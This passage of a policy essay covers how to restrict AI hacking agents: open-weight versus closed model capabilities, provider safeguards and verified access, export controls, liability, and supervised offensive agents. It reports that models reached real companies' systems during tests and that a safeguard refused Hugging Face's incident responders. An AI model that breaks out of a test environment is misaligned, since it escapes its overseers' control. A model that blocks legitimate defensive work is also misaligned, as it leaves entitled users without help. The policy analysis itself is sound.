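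Restricting closed models gives defenders time if those models are well ahead of open-weight ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which British and American government institutes published on 23 July 2026. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated company network in one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven in ten. A closed model had first completed the network in April, so an open-weight model matched that milestone about three months later, though less reliably.

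The gap was wider on a harder task, a set of 41 exploit-writing challenges. The best closed models took full control of the target program in about 20 of them, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Access controls might therefore delay the spread of the most advanced skills longer than they delay attacks on weakly protected networks. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these figures compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

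Some open-weight models are too large for most people to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and needs far more computing power than most criminals own. Many would have to rent that power from a hosting company, which could monitor its customers. Governments have paid less attention to hosting companies than to model developers. Smaller open models don't need a host, and Happe and colleagues cite research in which some of them already performed competitively on hacking tasks.

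### Provider monitoring and verified access

A provider that can see its customers' requests can block the clearest abuse. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that detect and block requests for help with activities such as ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. Few honest customers need help with these. Requests to test a server for weaknesses are much harder to judge, because an honest tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing.

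Blocking all such requests would mostly affect honest people. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with penetration testing, and ten are attackers. A safeguard that refuses 90% of the attackers and 5% of the others will turn away nine attackers and about 50 honest users. The provider can make the safeguard more lenient, but more attackers will get through.

A model's refusal can hinder defenders who are responding to an attack. In July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the test described earlier, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate. The model's safeguards blocked the work, according to Happe and colleagues, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. This is a strong practical argument for keeping open-weight models available to defenders, even though attackers can use them too.

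Verified access is meant to reduce the number of honest users who are wrongly refused. The provider checks who a customer is and what work they do, then allows approved customers to do things it would refuse to others. Anthropic routes riskier dual-use requests through its Cyber Verification Program. In the invented example, if the provider approved 80% of the honest users in advance, the number it wrongly refused would fall from about 50 to about 10.

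An incident response team would need to get approval before an attack, because it can't wait several days for a background check while an intruder is in the network. A large company can plan for that, but a clinic that calls a local IT contractor on the night of an attack depends on the contractor having already applied.

Verification establishes who opened an account, but not who is using it or whether a network's owner has agreed to a test. A thief with a verified customer's key would get that customer's privileges, so these keys are more valuable to steal than ordinary ones. The provider still has to watch for unusual activity and limit what each key can do.

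Whoever runs the scheme gains a lot of power over who can defend themselves well. Happe and colleagues worry that providers could exclude people unfairly, and note that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos. They also prefer open-weight models in general, for transparency and to help defenders. Even so, they recommend that developers keep models with offensive capabilities closed and check customers' identities.

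### Export rules

Governments have tried to control attack software as they control some military equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, added tools for intrusion software to its lists in 2013. The European Union has similar controls in a 2021 regulation. These rules are suited to a company's sales of surveillance systems to foreign governments, because officials can identify the seller, the buyer and the product, and can refuse a licence.

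The Wassenaar Arrangement's first export controls on intrusion software were so broad that security researchers and companies objected that they might need a licence to tell a colleague abroad about a vulnerability, or to run a programme that rewards foreigners for finding flaws. The United States declined to implement the controls as written, and the members narrowed them in 2017 to allow for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Happe and colleagues want any future rules to define the controlled software narrowly and explicitly exempt research, and they want security researchers involved in the drafting.

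The revised rules would still be poorly suited to restricting ARTEX. Wassenaar's lists exempt public-domain software, defined as software available without restrictions on further distribution. A framework that anyone can download and copy will usually qualify. China is also outside the arrangement, and criminals who exchange copies privately are unlikely to apply for licences.

In June 2026 the US government tried controlling models instead. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

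The order was enforceable because the owner of a hosted model can turn it off. But the order cut off defenders along with potential attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to such models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that other countries now have to plan for losing it. Among other precautions, they recommend keeping open-weight models as a fallback. If many governments and companies do this, an export rule meant to control powerful models could increase demand for open-weight models, which nobody can turn off.

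### Liability

Breaking into a network without permission is a crime in most countries, whether or not an agent does the work. The harder legal question is whether the people who made, shared or hosted the tool should also be liable.

Some countries' laws cover tools as well as break-ins. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a hacking tool while believing that somebody is likely to use it for a crime. Germany also bans hacking tools, but its constitutional court ruled in 2009 that the ban applies to programs made for criminal purposes, not to dual-use software that criminals misuse. Prosecutors would probably struggle to convict a developer whose purpose was genuine testing.

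Unlike ARTEX's author in July, anyone who still distributes the tool after the author's statement and the FBI's alert can hardly claim to be unaware of the misuse. But the copies still have legitimate uses, so knowing about the misuse may not be enough to make distribution a crime. A national court may also have no practical power over a distributor who lives abroad or whose name it doesn't know.

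Happe and colleagues argue that the user who gives an agent a task remains morally, rather than legally, responsible for what it foreseeably does, and can't pass all of that responsibility on to the developer or the model's provider. They also consider philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal that everyone who helped cause a harmful outcome is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. On that view, the framework's author and the model's developer would share the responsibility.

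Happe and colleagues raise an objection with a thought experiment. A developer gives a testing agent the best safeguards available, but a user later connects a new model that can get past them in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The developer helped cause the harm, but Happe and colleagues think it would be unfair to blame the developer as if he or she had known.

The developer of a framework like ARTEX can only partly rely on this defence. Even if the scale of the misuse surprised them, they could have foreseen that somebody would misuse free software that automates break-ins. But if foreseeing some misuse were enough for liability, the makers of Metasploit and every university that teaches hacking would be liable too. A more workable standard might be whether the developer took reasonable precautions. Happe and colleagues suggest several, such as logging what the agent does,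 testing it with at least two models and publishing a safety review that covers how others might modify it.

Liability would affect companies most, because they have money and reputations to lose. ThreatBook had reason to act when attackers abused a product it had just bought. A stricter rule might make a company test its tools more carefully before release, but it could also lead individual developers to publish anonymously, leaving nobody to fix problems or answer questions.

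### Whether defenders should build attack agents

If these controls can only slow attackers down, defenders might want the same kind of agents. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders can predict attacks by AI agents only by developing offensive agents themselves. Like Herley, they start from the scarcity of skilled attackers, which cheap agents reduce. They consider attacks by AI agents inevitable because safeguards in a model don't stop people who control their own copy of it.

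They want better tests that cover whole attacks, agents trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, and rules that confine those agents to audited cyber ranges. Developers would then use what the agents learned to train other agents that can only defend. The proposal does not include more public releases like ARTEX.

The case for attack agents is strongest where minor weaknesses combine into a serious one. A scanner that rates each flaw separately can miss the combination, while an agent that tries to break in may find it. But defenders don't necessarily need ever stronger attack agents just because attackers have them. Many organisations are already slow to fix known weaknesses, and an agent that finds 500 more would be of little use to a team that can fix only 20 a month.

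Confinement has also proved harder than Zhuo and colleagues' proposal suggests. After they published it in February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had reached real companies' systems during tests. An audited range is safe only if its isolation works, and most universities have far fewer resources than those developers. It is also unclear how an agent could learn to recognise exploitable flaws without becoming better at exploiting them. Zhuo and colleagues argue about what defenders need but have no experiment comparing organisations with and without such agents.

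Happe and colleagues are more cautious, though they agree that strong defence requires understanding attackers. They want researchers to favour work that helps defenders more than attackers, and to keep the offensive parts behind controlled access. They worry about even unoriginal improvements if these make attacks much cheaper. Their position might permit most of what Zhuo and colleagues propose, if the agents stay in the range. The two groups would disagree more about a project whose main result was a better attacker.

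Happe and colleagues also want a person to supervise any agent that works outside a contained test. They note that human approval can prevent a tester's agent from accidentally damaging a hospital's systems, but it does not stop a criminal, who will simply approve the attack. The operators of GTG-1002 had approval steps, and CyberStrikeAI advertised human oversight and an auditable record of its work. These features help attackers stay organised as well as helping honest users keep control.

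Regulators could still require testing companies and their customers to supervise agents in regulated industries, where regulators already have powers of inspection. The supervisor also has to be skilled enough to overrule the agent. Happe and colleagues fear that agents will take over the simple scans and log reviews that junior staff now learn from. A supervisor who has never tested a network by hand may not notice that the agent is about to enter a system that the client doesn't own.
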